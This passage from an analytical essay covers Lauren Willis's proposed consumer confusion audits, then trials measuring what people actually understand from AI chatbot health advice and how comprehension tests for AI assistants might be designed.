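After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress told regulators to improve the forms that explain a mortgage to the borrower. The new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) spent three years developing and testing replacements. According to Willis, the new forms raised the share of people who understood some key features of a mortgage by about 15%. Test participants read the forms in a laboratory, with no distractions, marketing or sales talk.

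Willis doubts that the gain would survive in a lender's office. Her main evidence is an experiment in which people who read a new mortgage form in silence became better at telling whether the loan had a fixed or an adjustable rate, but the improvement disappeared when the experimenter chatted to them. *Is time up for mandated disclosure?* (Willis, 2019) describes this experiment straight after the CFPB's three years of work, which makes it sound like a test of the same forms. Her 2015 article explains that the forms in the experiment came from a different government department, so it did not test the CFPB's forms, though they may be just as vulnerable.

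US regulators also developed a standard notice explaining how financial firms share customers' personal data. In laboratory tests, just over 40% of participants could use it to compare firms, choose the bank that shared less and give a correct reason. This was harder than explaining one line of a medicine leaflet, but the notice was supposed to help people make that choice. It nevertheless became a "safe harbor", meaning that a firm that uses it has complied with the law whether or not its customers understand it.

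### How to build a confusion audit

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission, the country's financial regulator, considered whether Willis's idea could work in practice. To inform the regulator, *Customer Confusion Audits* (Willis, Hastak and King, 2018) reviewed how American law already deals with confused customers. In the paper, a confusion audit tests whether a firm's customers are confused about key facts, and a confusion cap is the largest share of them who may be confused about a key fact. Key facts include what a product costs, the limits on its benefits and whether the customer has bought anything. The benefits themselves can mostly be left out because firms advertise them anyway.

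The regulator then has to decide whether confusion includes ignorance as well as false belief, and whether the firm must have caused the confusion or only profited from it. American laws differ on both points. A company that sues another over a misleading advertisement must show that the advertisement created a false belief. But if a law requires a customer's informed consent, ignorance from any source makes the consent invalid.

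People who aren't told a fact often come to believe something false. One card company listed every charge on its monthly statements except a 1% fee for converting foreign currency, which appeared only in the small print of the cardholder agreement. A court found this deceptive, because customers would reasonably assume that a statement listing the other charges listed them all.

The regulator must also decide how well customers have to understand a fact. Someone may know that an insurance policy excludes "pre-existing conditions" without realising that this includes the back pain they mentioned to a doctor years ago. Researchers working on American court cases rarely test this kind of understanding. They usually ask people whether a fee exists, not how much they would pay.

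### Whom to ask, and what to compare them with

In an audit, a random sample of the firm's actual customers answer questions about their own purchases without first being given a document. This is harder than a leaflet test, where readers can consult the leaflet, but it reflects everything that shaped the customers' understanding, including advertisements, sales talk and advice from friends. People can learn a surprising amount from such sources. In a survey of Facebook users that Willis describes, more than three-quarters had never read the terms of service, yet a majority understood 21 of the 25 terms that affected their privacy.

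Another reason to test customers instead of texts is that firms increasingly show each person a different advertisement, price or web page, so a regulator may have no standard text to test. An AI assistant's answers present the same difficulty.

An audit of this kind has no control group because it measures how many customers are confused, not why. Showing that a particular advertisement caused the confusion requires an experiment. Researchers randomly assign people to see either the real advertisement or, in the control group, the same advertisement with the suspect part corrected or removed. Suppose that 35% of the first group and 20% of the control group wrongly believe that a card has no annual fee. The suspect wording then accounts for 15 percentage points, and the other 20 have other causes. A law against deceptive advertising might cover only the 15 points, but a cap on confused customers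 would count all 35.

### What American courts accept

Courts may look for evidence of confusion in their own reading of a document, customer testimony, complaints, refund requests, a firm's internal research and emails, and surveys and experiments by experts. Willis and colleagues point out that customers who testify may not be typical, and that volunteers in an experiment may not care much about the product.

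When researchers do measure a confusion rate, about 10% is usually enough for a court to find against the firm. In one case, 10.5% was enough to show a deceptive practice, although in another, 11% was not enough to prove false advertising against a competitor. The courts have never given a clear reason for choosing 10%.

This looks stricter than the European leaflet rule, which accepts a warning that four readers in 20 fail to find or understand. But a reader who cannot find a warning has not necessarily formed a false belief, and the figure in advertising cases is often net of the confusion in the control group. A court may also punish a firm that reaches the American threshold, while a company that misses the leaflet rule's pass mark only has to revise its text.

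Many American laws require firms to disclose facts in a "clear and conspicuous" way. Some courts have treated this as a rule about presentation rather than comprehension, checking the type size or looking for capital letters, even though capitals are harder to read. In a case about car leases, Samuel Alito, then an appeals court judge, held that a disclosure could be clear if an expert could understand it. He reasoned that if the average customer had to understand every method of calculating a charge, the law would in effect ban the complicated ones. Willis replies that a comprehension standard should do exactly that. She thinks a firm that can't explain a charge to the people who pay it should usually simplify the charge.

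### Setting the cap

A confusion cap has no obvious right level. Ideally, a regulator would keep lowering it until the cost of informing one more customer exceeded the benefit, but neither is easy to measure.

Another approach bases the standard on how many informed customers a market needs. Economists estimated in 1979 that if about a third of customers compare prices, competition will bring the price down for everyone. Their model assumed that sellers offered every customer the same product and could not tell who was well informed. Firms that can identify uninformed customers can charge them more, so the informed third no longer protects the rest. Willis and colleagues suggest capping the share of uninformed customers at 10% in markets where firms could profitably exploit them until 90% of customers knew the key facts.

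A regulator could also require every firm to match the best in its industry in customer understanding, but this fails when the whole industry is confusing. Many people who take out a payday loan, a small and expensive loan due on their next payday, renew it repeatedly and may not foresee the total cost. A lender could beat its rivals while most of its customers remained confused. Willis and colleagues would therefore compare payday loans with other short-term borrowing, such as credit cards.

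The simplest method they describe is to start with a lenient cap and tighten it over time. This would suit a new rule, because early audits would show what firms can achieve. In the United States, the FDA has made similar judgments without an agreed method. Willis reports that it rejected non-prescription medicines when 24% of people wrongly chose to use them and accepted others when 5% did, but gave no rationale for these figures.

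### Sanctions

The mildest sanction Willis considers is to use audit results to decide which firms to investigate. A stronger one is to fine firms more the further they fall short, and to let firms that do well wait longer until their next audit. She prefers this to a single pass mark, which gives firms no reason to do better than pass. A regulator could also make a bank refund some of the fees it collected from confused customers, or treat a failed audit as proof of deception.

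The sanction most closely tied to the harm bars a firm from enforcing a term that its customers do not understand. In a 2015 review for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, James Grimmelmann called this the most elegant remedy. If a firm could test every customer, a fee would apply only to those who understood it. That would protect customers well but reward them for pretending not to understand, a problem that grows with the size of the fee.

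Willis suggests that courts could first try the idea on firms that have already misled people. Willis describes such court orders in an article whose abstract is quoted by Tushnet (2017). They would require a firm to reduce confusion, or the harm from it, to a set level by a deadline, and to pay independent auditors to check.

An American order from the 1970s came close to setting a comprehension standard. The makers of the soft drink Hawaiian Punch had suggested for years that it was mostly fruit juice. To settle a deception case, they agreed to keep educating the public until 67% of all fruit-drink consumers, 80% of likely customers or 95% of recent buyers knew that the drink contained less than 20% juice. It took ten years to reach the first of these targets, and even then only about 70% of recent buyers knew.

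The slow progress could mean that false beliefs are hard to correct or, as Willis suggests, that the firm had little reason to hurry. It had put the juice content on the package but could have done much more, such as running a competition to guess the figure or adding more juice. One case cannot settle the matter, and Willis still wrote in *Consumer-Facing Competition Remedies* (2023) that the effectiveness of performance-based remedies in competition law "remains to be seen".

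### How firms could game the test

If a regulator punishes low scores, firms will look for easy ways to raise them, such as publishing the answers or coaching their customers. Willis is not very worried about this, because a customer who learns the size of a fee to pass a test still knows the fee. This reply is good for simple facts but weaker for questions that require judgement, since people can memorise a correct answer without being able to use it.

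Willis's own sample questions have a different weakness. They are true-or-false statements such as "This firm will not use information about you to sell you products", and some are worded so that the right answer is "false". This catches people who agree with everything, but not people who guess. If 60% of customers know the answer to a question and the rest guess, about 80% will get it right, enough to meet the benchmark in her overdraft example. Auditors would have to correct for guessing or ask open questions, as leaflet testers do. Willis also wants regulators to interview small samples of customers in depth, to check that the test still measures understanding. She compares the risk that it won't to a problem in pollution control, where some factories built taller chimneys so that monitors on the ground would record cleaner air.

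A firm can also raise its score by getting rid of customers who are hard to inform. Suppose 700 of a bank's 1,000 customers understand a fee. If the bank drives away 200 of the 300 who don't, its score rises from 70% to 87.5%, though no one has learned anything. Willis accepts that firms might steer their marketing away from people with low literacy, but replies that disclosure already favours educated customers and that some people are better off without a product they would misuse. The second point may be true of a payday loan, but hardly of a basic bank account. Auditors could make the tactic easier to detect by reporting who the firm's customers are, and who has left, alongside the score.

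Audits would cost small firms more per customer. If 80% of customers understand a fee, an auditor needs to question about 245 people to estimate that share to within 5 percentage points at a bank with a million customers. At a firm with 500 customers, the auditor would still need to question about 165, a third of the total. Willis would have the regulator pay for these tests or exempt small firms. Ian Ayres and Alan Schwartz, who proposed a similar test for contract terms, would have limited it to sellers with more than 500 employees or $20 million in annual retail sales.

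Finally, somebody has to choose the questions. A test could cover what data a firm collects, who sees it, how long the firm keeps it or how well the firm protects it, and few customers would know all of this. Willis suggests starting with the facts that the law already requires firms to disclose. Choosing among them would be contentious, but a regulator has to make the same choice when it writes a disclosure form. The firm should not choose the questions, because it could ask about whatever its customers already know.

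### How the rules compare

Some existing laws contain parts of this scheme. Willis notes that EU food law requires sellers to have scientific evidence that the average consumer understands the nutrition claims on the front of a package. In 1948, the US Securities and Exchange Commission ruled against an investment adviser, Arleen Hughes, because some of her clients had not understood that she was selling them her own securities. The Commission judged the clients' actual understanding, but only after the sales.

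The UK's Consumer Duty applies across the financial industry and took effect for most products in July 2023. Under the Duty, the Financial Conduct Authority requires firms to communicate in a way that their retail customers are likely to understand. Where appropriate, firms must test communications before using them and monitor their effects afterwards. The Duty sets no pass mark and does not require an independent tester, so firms have much more discretion than medicine companies do in practice.

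| Rule or proposal | Who runs the test | When | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| European leaflet rule | The company or a firm it hires | Before sale | Whether readers can find and explain facts in the text |
| US mortgage forms | The regulator | Before lenders had to use the forms | Whether people understand a loan from the form |
| UK Consumer Duty | The firm | Before and after it sends a communication, where appropriate | Whether customers are likely to understand the communication, and how it affects them |
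| Willis's proposal | An independent auditor | Regularly, while the product is on sale | What real customers know, whatever the source |

Willis proposes that firms pay the auditors but that regulators assign them at random, because before the 2008 crisis credit rating agencies had been too generous to the firms that hired them. The leaflet rule has no such protection, but adding one would be fairly easy.

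A leaflet test can show which sentence needs fixing, while an audit may show that 30% of customers are confused without showing why. But an audit would also count customers who never opened the envelope, and a leaflet test leaves them out. A firm facing regular audits would probably still want to test its texts first, to find out what to change.

Neither kind of test shows that people made a good choice. Willis concedes in *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Quest for Consumer Comprehension* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2015) that comprehension may often be "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a transaction to leave the customer better off. She gives the example of a financial reporter at the *New York Times* who bought a house he could not afford. She would therefore test whether some products suit their buyers, much as the FDA's self-selection studies do for medicines. Payday loans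 are a clear case, because more than a third of borrowers said they would have accepted a loan on any terms.

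## What people take away from AI answers

Willis's audits would measure what customers know after everything a firm has told them. Nobody audits AI assistants like this, but a trial at Oxford came close. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave people a medical problem and a chatbot, then scored the people's conclusions rather than the chatbot's text.

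### The Oxford trial

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and revised them until they agreed on what each patient should do, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Four other doctors listed the conditions each patient might have.

The 1,298 participants, adults living in the UK, each imagined being the patient in one or two scenarios. They chose what to do and named the conditions they had in mind. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, who could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group searched the internet or relied on what they already knew. The researchers also gave each scenario directly to the models.

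| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

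The chatbots made no detectable difference to what people decided to do. Across all four groups, 43% of choices were right, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing, and people in every group tended to underestimate how serious the problem was. With 600 answers per group, the trial could have missed an improvement of a few percentage points, but it is very unlikely to have missed the roughly 20 points that GPT-4o's users would have gained by copying the model's own choices.

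People with a chatbot were less likely to name a relevant condition than the control group, who had no chatbot and whose odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13). If a third of chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group would have. This result matters less than the one on actions, because the student with the headache can call an ambulance without having heard of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain.

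### Where the information got lost

GPT-4o could identify a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases but mentioned one in only 65.7% of its conversations. This first drop of 29 percentage points occurred before participants had anything useful to read.

To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the participant's first message left out information that the model needed. The participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16, whereas a doctor would have asked about them. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study in which doctors reached the eventually accepted diagnosis for 66 of 80 new outpatients just by reading the referral letter and questioning the patient.

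Users' omissions probably don't explain the whole loss. The models sometimes misread what people told them, and twice they gave too much weight to a minor detail, such as a mention of Saudi Arabia. The comparison is also slightly biased against the conversations, because the researchers asked the models directly for relevant conditions, while a participant who typed only "what should I do?" might have received good advice that named none.

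A leaflet-style test that gave people a finished answer and asked them to explain it would miss this loss. Leaflets avoid this problem because they give every reader the same warnings.

Participants also lost information after the model had answered. Fewer than 34.5% of them named a relevant condition, so at most about half of those whose conversation with GPT-4o included one named it. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were right. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were right, so they did little better than picking at random from the model's suggestions. One participant trusted an answer because the AI "seemed pretty confident". A user test is designed to catch failures at this stage, but better wording alone would not have fixed this one, because the models' answers mixed right and wrong conditions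 and gave people little help in telling them apart.

The answers also varied in ways users could not have anticipated. When two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage in very similar words, a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Another conversation included part of an American phone number and the Australian emergency number, which are of little use in Britain. Some participants noticed mistakes and steered the conversation away from them.

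The participants were healthy people paid £2.25 to imagine being ill. Someone in real pain might describe it more fully, or be too frightened to describe it well. But unlike real patients, the participants had a written description of their symptoms in front of them, and many still left out important ones.

### Exams and simulated patients as substitutes

Bean and colleagues tried two ways of predicting these failures without testing people, and neither worked. Developers would prefer to avoid such testing because it is slow.

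The researchers first gave the models 236 questions about the conditions in the scenarios, taken from MedQA, a widely used set of medical licensing questions. The models usually scored above 60%, which is roughly the pass mark for human doctors. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of the people using that model got the scenario right.

The second was to replace the participants with simulated users, language models prompted to play the patient. Across 300 conversations, the simulated users chose the right action 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, well above the human scores.

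The simulation did not show which scenarios cause people the most trouble, so a developer could not fix its results just by correcting for scores that are too high. For naming conditions, simulated and human scores were unrelated. For choosing an action, people scored only about two or three points higher on scenarios where simulated patients scored 10 points higher, and that estimate is uncertain. The simulated patients were also far too alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one.

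Newer models may play patients better, but two studies from 2026 found similar faults outside medicine. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 451 people with 31 simulated users on 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative and showed little of the vagueness or frustration of real customers, so AI systems succeeded more often with them than with people. The simulated users also gave more positive feedback than people did.

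In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for similar tasks. Using a different model to simulate the customer changed the measured success rate by up to 9 percentage points. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. A safety test that relies on simulated users could therefore be least reliable for the people the product already serves badly.

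Neither study was about comprehension, which is harder to simulate. A language model playing a patient understands words like "oedema", so it is a poor substitute for readers who don't.

### What has changed since 2024

The Oxford participants used the chatbots between August and October 2024, and developers have since replaced all three models with much stronger ones. More medical knowledge should improve advice on what to do, where even GPT-4o alone was wrong about a third of the time. It would do little to help people name conditions, since the models alone already named them in more than 90% of cases. For that, the models would have to ask better questions and give clearer answers. Newer models may well do both, but nobody appears to have repeated the trial with models from 2026.

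A larger trial of the same kind has finished, but its results do not seem to have been published. The registry entry for Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* records 6,360 participants and a completion date of July 2025. According to Veeva's listing, the trial compares people using the chatbot DeepSeek with people using a search engine and with their own first guess. Even this trial would cover only models from early 2025.

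The most informative recent trial with real patients comes from Google. Between November 2025 and May 2026, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 American adults who wanted to prepare for a doctor's appointment. All used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, but with different hidden instructions. The control version had only brief instructions. The other version, which came in two lengths, first asked about the patient's symptoms, history and reason for the visit, then explained what to expect and listed questions for the doctor.

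| Outcome | Brief instructions | Structured preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians judged the preparation comprehensive | 50.6% | 67.2% |
| Clinicians judged it suited to the patient's situation | 90.4% | 98.9% |
| Patients felt prepared for the visit | 57.0% | 73.8% |
| Patients felt confident about what to ask | 67.1% | 81.4% |

The result suggests that a developer could reduce the first loss in the Oxford trial by instructing the existing model to ask more questions, without building a better one. However, the structured version differed in several ways, so the questions may not account for all of the improvement.

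The trial also does not show whether patients understood what they had read, because their survey answers describe how they felt. They completed the survey for only 460 of the 866 conversations. Nobody in the trial prepared without AI, so it had no equivalent of the Oxford control group. Clinicians' and patients' ratings were not significantly correlated, so a company that measured only satisfaction would learn little about the quality of its answers.

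Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes a smaller study in which doctors watched every conversation. They never had to stop one for safety reasons, though they corrected or added to as many as six. The result is encouraging, but the study had no comparison group, and with only 98 patients, the true rate of conversations that need stopping could still be nearly 4%.

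Newer models still give inconsistent advice. HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System* reports an experiment in which researchers entered the same cases several times. In 42% of cases, GPT-5's recommendation on what care to seek was right on some attempts and wrong on others. Newer models had fewer cases that they always got wrong, but more that they got right only some of the time.

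### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for medical questions. The next month, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues published a test of its triage, or its advice on how urgently a patient needs care. The test used 60 clinical scenarios, according to MedBound Times' *ChatGPT Health Missed Over Half of Medical Emergencies in AI Triage Test*. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a paper on a new triage test, reports that in Ramaswamy's test ChatGPT Health rated 51.6% of clear emergencies as less urgent than they were and recommended too much care in 64.8% of the cases that people could have managed at home.

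OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect how people use ChatGPT Health. A spokesperson told reporters that the product is meant for conversations with follow-up questions (Advisory Board, 2026). The company has an interest in saying so, but three researchers in Australia who declared no competing interests made a similar objection and tested it.

Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) pointed out in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* that the original test resembled an exam. The model had to choose A, B, C or D, use only the information in the message, and answer even if it would normally have asked a question first. They gave five other models an asthma emergency 25 times requiring them to choose a letter and 25 times letting them answer in their own words.

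| Model | Right with a forced choice | Right in its own words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

A rule about how to answer made three models look dangerous instead of perfect. Across all 17 scenarios in the reply, the effect was much smaller. The models were right 63.6% of the time under exam conditions and 70.1% of the time when they received messages like those a patient might type, so they were still wrong on about three in ten of those messages.

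The reply has its own weaknesses. The researchers could not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in their region, and they wrote their own scenarios. Two of the tested models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, marked the free-text answers, including their own. With prompts from the original study, the results were mixed. GPT-5.2 recognised all 32 versions of two emergencies despite the exam format, while Claude Opus 4.6 recognised only 16. Removing the exam rules from these prompts helped some models and made others worse. The format clearly matters, but the reply's title claims too much, and its results do not show that ChatGPT Health is safe.

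No patient read an answer in either study. This matters because, as *CARE-Bench* describes, an answer can contain sound medical information and still leave a lay person unsure what to do now. A model asked to extract the main recommendation may report "emergency care", while someone struggling to breathe may stop reading at the paragraph about inhalers. The Oxford trial is a reason not to assume that people who are given correct advice will act on it correctly.

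### Comprehension of text written by a model

A few experiments have tested readers directly. The largest is Google's *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had Gemini simplify 31 short texts on subjects that included medical research, law and finance, while keeping as much of the original information as possible. They randomly assigned 4,563 people to read the originals, the simplified versions or both, and asked two multiple-choice questions about each text.

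Readers of the simplified versions answered 48.2% of questions correctly, compared with 44.3% for readers of the originals. The gain was much larger for medical research papers (14.6 percentage points) than for finance (5.5) or law (3.5). The gain was about the same whether or not people could look back at the text while answering.

These scores are low, given that guessing among the five options would get one question in five right. Assuming people guessed whenever they didn't know an answer, they knew about 30% of the answers with the original texts and 35% with the simplified ones. Research papers are harder than medicine leaflets, and the questions may have been harder too, so the figures aren't directly comparable with the European pass mark. But they show that simplifying a text can leave most of the difficulty in place.

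Simplification also made readers more confident, including in biology and literature, where the paper's abstract lists no gain in comprehension. Users who feel sure they understood a simplified answer may be less likely to check it.

The pilot studies also showed why leaflet testers prefer interviews. When Guidroz and colleagues asked online participants to answer in their own words, many replies were too short to score, perhaps because people wanted to finish quickly. The researchers switched to multiple choice, which is easier to mark but lets people guess.

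An AI assistant can adapt an explanation to the person asking, as well as simplify a fixed text. *RELAY* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 50 Americans who had no medical training. Each person read three summaries of medical research that experts had written for the public. For three other pieces of research, they asked a chatbot based on GPT-5.2 at least three questions, and the model then wrote them a personal summary.

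The average comprehension score rose from 9.03 with the expert summaries to 9.83 with the personal ones (95% interval for the gain, 0.21 to 1.39). Of the 50 participants, 27 scored higher with the personal summaries and 13 scored lower. Some of those whose scores fell most had conversations that drifted into speculation or away from the main findings.

Personalisation may not fully explain the better results. Everyone read the expert summaries first, so practice could have helped with the later ones. People had also discussed the research with the chatbot before they read the personal summary, which gave them a second chance to learn the same facts. The 50 participants were those who stayed to the end, out of 83 who completed the first stage. Chan and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which readers rated summaries by language models about as highly as human ones but understood them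 less well.

Participants rated the personal summaries higher on all nine qualities they were asked about, including simplicity and faithfulness to the research. But these ratings barely correlated with how much people had understood.

The researchers separately measured how personalisation affects accuracy. Giving GPT-5.2 a profile of the reader raised the share of the reader's questions its summary covered from 42.5% to 56.4%, but the share of its added explanations that the researchers could verify in medical literature fell from 64.2% to 50.9%. An explanation that failed this check was not necessarily false, because the check used only five short extracts from the literature and GPT-5.2 itself judged the match. But the drop appeared in all five models tested. The summaries also reinforced prejudices about particular groups in up to 6.5% of cases with one small model, though never with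 the two GPT models.

The personal summary would score well on a comprehension test despite the doubtful explanations, because readers can understand a false statement. Someone would have to check the accuracy of each personal summary separately.

Models also have trouble adjusting how difficult a text is. Panigrahi and August (2026), in *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, asked several recent models to answer 98 scientific questions at five levels, from college student to senior researcher. Even the best model increased the amount of jargon at every step for only 46% of the questions. This is a strict standard, since five texts in random order would meet it less than 1% of the time. The study did not test whether readers understood the answers, but it suggests that users who ask for a simpler answer will not always get one.

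### What warnings do

Most chatbots display a warning such as "AI can make mistakes". Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) compared this warning with much fuller ones in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, an experiment with 500 American adults. A baseline group of 116 people saw only the usual warning. The other 384 first went through a series of cards, each describing a risk and showing a health conversation with an unsuitable AI reply. Some people's cards covered risks specific to health, and some also explained how language models work. Everyone then looked at the same five health conversations with a chatbot.

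People who had seen the cards trusted AI for health information less than the baseline group did, with an average of 2.73 compared with 3.13 on a scale from 1 to 5. Cards about health lowered trust more than general ones. Explaining how the models work made no clear difference.

The cards did not make people more confident about deciding when to rely on AI, although the researchers had expected them to. Average confidence was 3.97 with the usual line and 3.85 with the cards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who knew more about AI reported more confidence after seeing the cards, and people who dislike analytical thinking reported less. However, these findings come from 15 exploratory comparisons, so one or two could be flukes.

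The cards made people less inclined to prefer a chatbot to a search engine for medical questions and for help living with a condition. But for companionship, people preferred the chatbot whatever they had read.

Lower trust is an improvement only if people trusted the chatbot too much and become warier of its bad answers than of its good ones. The experiment did not measure this, because participants did not have to judge whether particular answers were right. Confidence is also an imperfect measure. In the baseline group, people with a weaker understanding of AI trusted it more and felt surer about when to rely on it, so some of them might have judged better if they had felt less sure.

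The experiment also cannot show whether the warning "AI can make mistakes" has any effect, because every group saw at least that warning. To test this, researchers would need to include a group that sees no warning and give participants some wrong answers to catch.

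## How a comprehension test for an AI assistant could be built

The developer of an AI assistant starts without four things that a company has before it first tests a medicine leaflet on readers: a finished text, an approved technical summary to check it against, a short list of critical messages, and the expectation that the wording will rarely change.

A test of an AI assistant can use a sample of its answers in place of a leaflet's fixed text, but the approved source is harder to replace. A test could check answers about medicines against the approved leaflets, and answers about tax against the tax authority's guidance. But there is no official answer to whether someone should leave their job, so a test with right and wrong answers has to leave such questions out.

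The critical messages also depend on who is asking, and experts may not agree on what they are. For Chan and colleagues' study of personal summaries, three medical annotators chose comprehension questions for the same ten pieces of research. Their choices overlapped by only 41%, and they settled the differences by discussion. A panel testing an assistant would have to do the same before anyone saw the answers.

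### Why accuracy has to be part of the test

Raynor, Blackwell and Middleton argue in *What do writers need to know about user testing?* that wording people don't understand usually does no harm, but that a picture is more dangerous because it can give them completely the wrong idea. When they tested a pictogram for "keep out of the reach of children", some people thought it meant the medicine was a contraceptive. They underestimate the risk of unclear wording, because a patient who doesn't understand a contraindication may take the medicine anyway. But people who know they are confused can ask a pharmacist, which people who have clearly understood a false statement have no reason to do.

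Suppose 5% of an assistant's answers on some subject are false. If 80% of readers understand what they read, 4% of readers form a false belief. If the developer makes the answers clearer and 95% understand them, the figure rises to 4.75%. A test of comprehension alone would still score the clearer answers higher.

Readers can't be relied on to catch errors in an AI assistant's answers. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants who did not know where the answers came from rated inaccurate AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as doctors' answers. Adding an explanation may not help. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while citing sources reduced misplaced trust.

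An answer should therefore count as a success only if it is correct, it includes the critical messages for that user, and the reader understands them. Omissions have to count as failures because a test that scored only the warnings that appeared would reward the assistant for leaving them out. If the assistant described the sore throat medicine without mentioning alcohol, for example, no reader could misunderstand the alcohol warning.

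*DischargeBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) shows one way to check accuracy. It tests chatbots that explain a hospital patient's discharge plan, using the discharge note as the approved source. The researchers split everything the chatbot writes into single claims, and a language model judges whether each claim is consistent with the note and medically appropriate. They also compared the model's judgments with doctors'. A regulator would probably want doctors to check at least a random share of the claims themselves.

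### Fixed notices and warnings

The leaflet method is easiest to apply to wording that every user sees, such as the note under the chat box saying that the assistant can make mistakes, or a panel with a crisis helpline. The developer could test this wording on the real screen, in the usual rounds of ten participants.

Official formats need testing as well. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to come with instructions for use that contain 12 kinds of information. *Transparency in Healthcare AI* (Spagnolli, Tolomini and colleagues, 2025) tested simplified versions of the 12 headings on 812 patients, managers, health professionals and IT experts. Participants had to choose the heading most likely to cover a question, such as which patients should not use the device. It found that people's questions fitted the headings poorly. Like the experiment with dummy leaflets, this study tested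 only whether people knew where to look.

A test of notices does not cover the assistant's answers. It can also overstate a notice's effect, because people may understand a warning without changing their behaviour. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes a 400-person experiment that compared a permanent disclaimer with two other ways of discouraging reliance on AI. The paper presents the experiment as evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour. It also notes that making advice harder to use can change how much people rely on it without helping them tell good advice from bad.

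### A random sample of answers

The tester collects users' questions, puts them to the version of the assistant that the public uses, and shows the answers to readers. The tester has to ask each question several times because the answers vary, and must not select only the best answer. A purely random sample of questions would include very few about overdoses, so the tester should draw a separate sample for each dangerous subject.

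Readers keep the answer in front of them while they are tested, as in a leaflet test. A procedure from *Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of assistants that ask clarifying questions, would make the test feel like a chat while letting the testers control the text. Participants in the study read a scenario, pressed a button to send a prewritten request, and saw a prepared answer after about ten seconds of simulated searching.

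Some of the test questions should be about things the answer leaves out. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about explanations of an AI system's credit decisions. They generally understood what the explanations stated, but when they looked for something the explanations did not contain, they often invented a plausible answer without noticing. An interviewer could ask readers of the answer about wine whether they can drive after taking the medicine. If the answer doesn't mention driving, the correct reply is that the information isn't there.

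Small rounds of testing are still useful for finding faults. Raynor and colleagues report that across more than 20,000 interviews, a serious problem usually showed up in the first two or three of a round. But an assistant writes a new answer for each user, so correcting one answer doesn't fix the others. The developer has to change the general pattern, for instance by instructing the model to put emergency advice first, and then test new answers.

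This kind of test misses everything that happens before the answer appears. In the Oxford trial, many people left out symptoms that the chatbot needed for its answer. Readers of a prepared answer also can't ask a follow-up question that might clear up their confusion.

### Whole conversations in set scenarios

The Oxford trial is the obvious model for a fuller test, in which people talk to the assistant themselves. It also shows why a control group matters, since many people would make the right choice without a chatbot. A control group is harder to arrange now, because many people would use a chatbot if they were told to do what they would normally do at home.

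People can learn what to look out for from a quiz given before the conversation. In *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues* (2025), researchers therefore tested factual understanding only afterwards, with 14 statements to agree or disagree with. They noted that measuring how much people learned would take two different questionnaires of equal difficulty.

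Testers can also plant errors. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), researchers put false information into a chatbot's answers and measured how much of it influenced participants' finished work. Some participants who relied too much on the chatbot hesitated and asked follow-up questions, but then adopted the answer anyway. A safety test could use this method to find out which dangerous errors people catch, as long as testers tell participants afterwards what was false.

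Set scenarios are less realistic than real illness, but nobody gets hurt. Bean and colleagues recommend moving to more realistic conditions only after assistants succeed in scenarios. In their experiment, they had to replace 98 participants because a technical fault stopped two of the models from replying in time. Leaving those people out made sense there, but a regulator would want to know how often the real product fails to answer.

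### Following up real users

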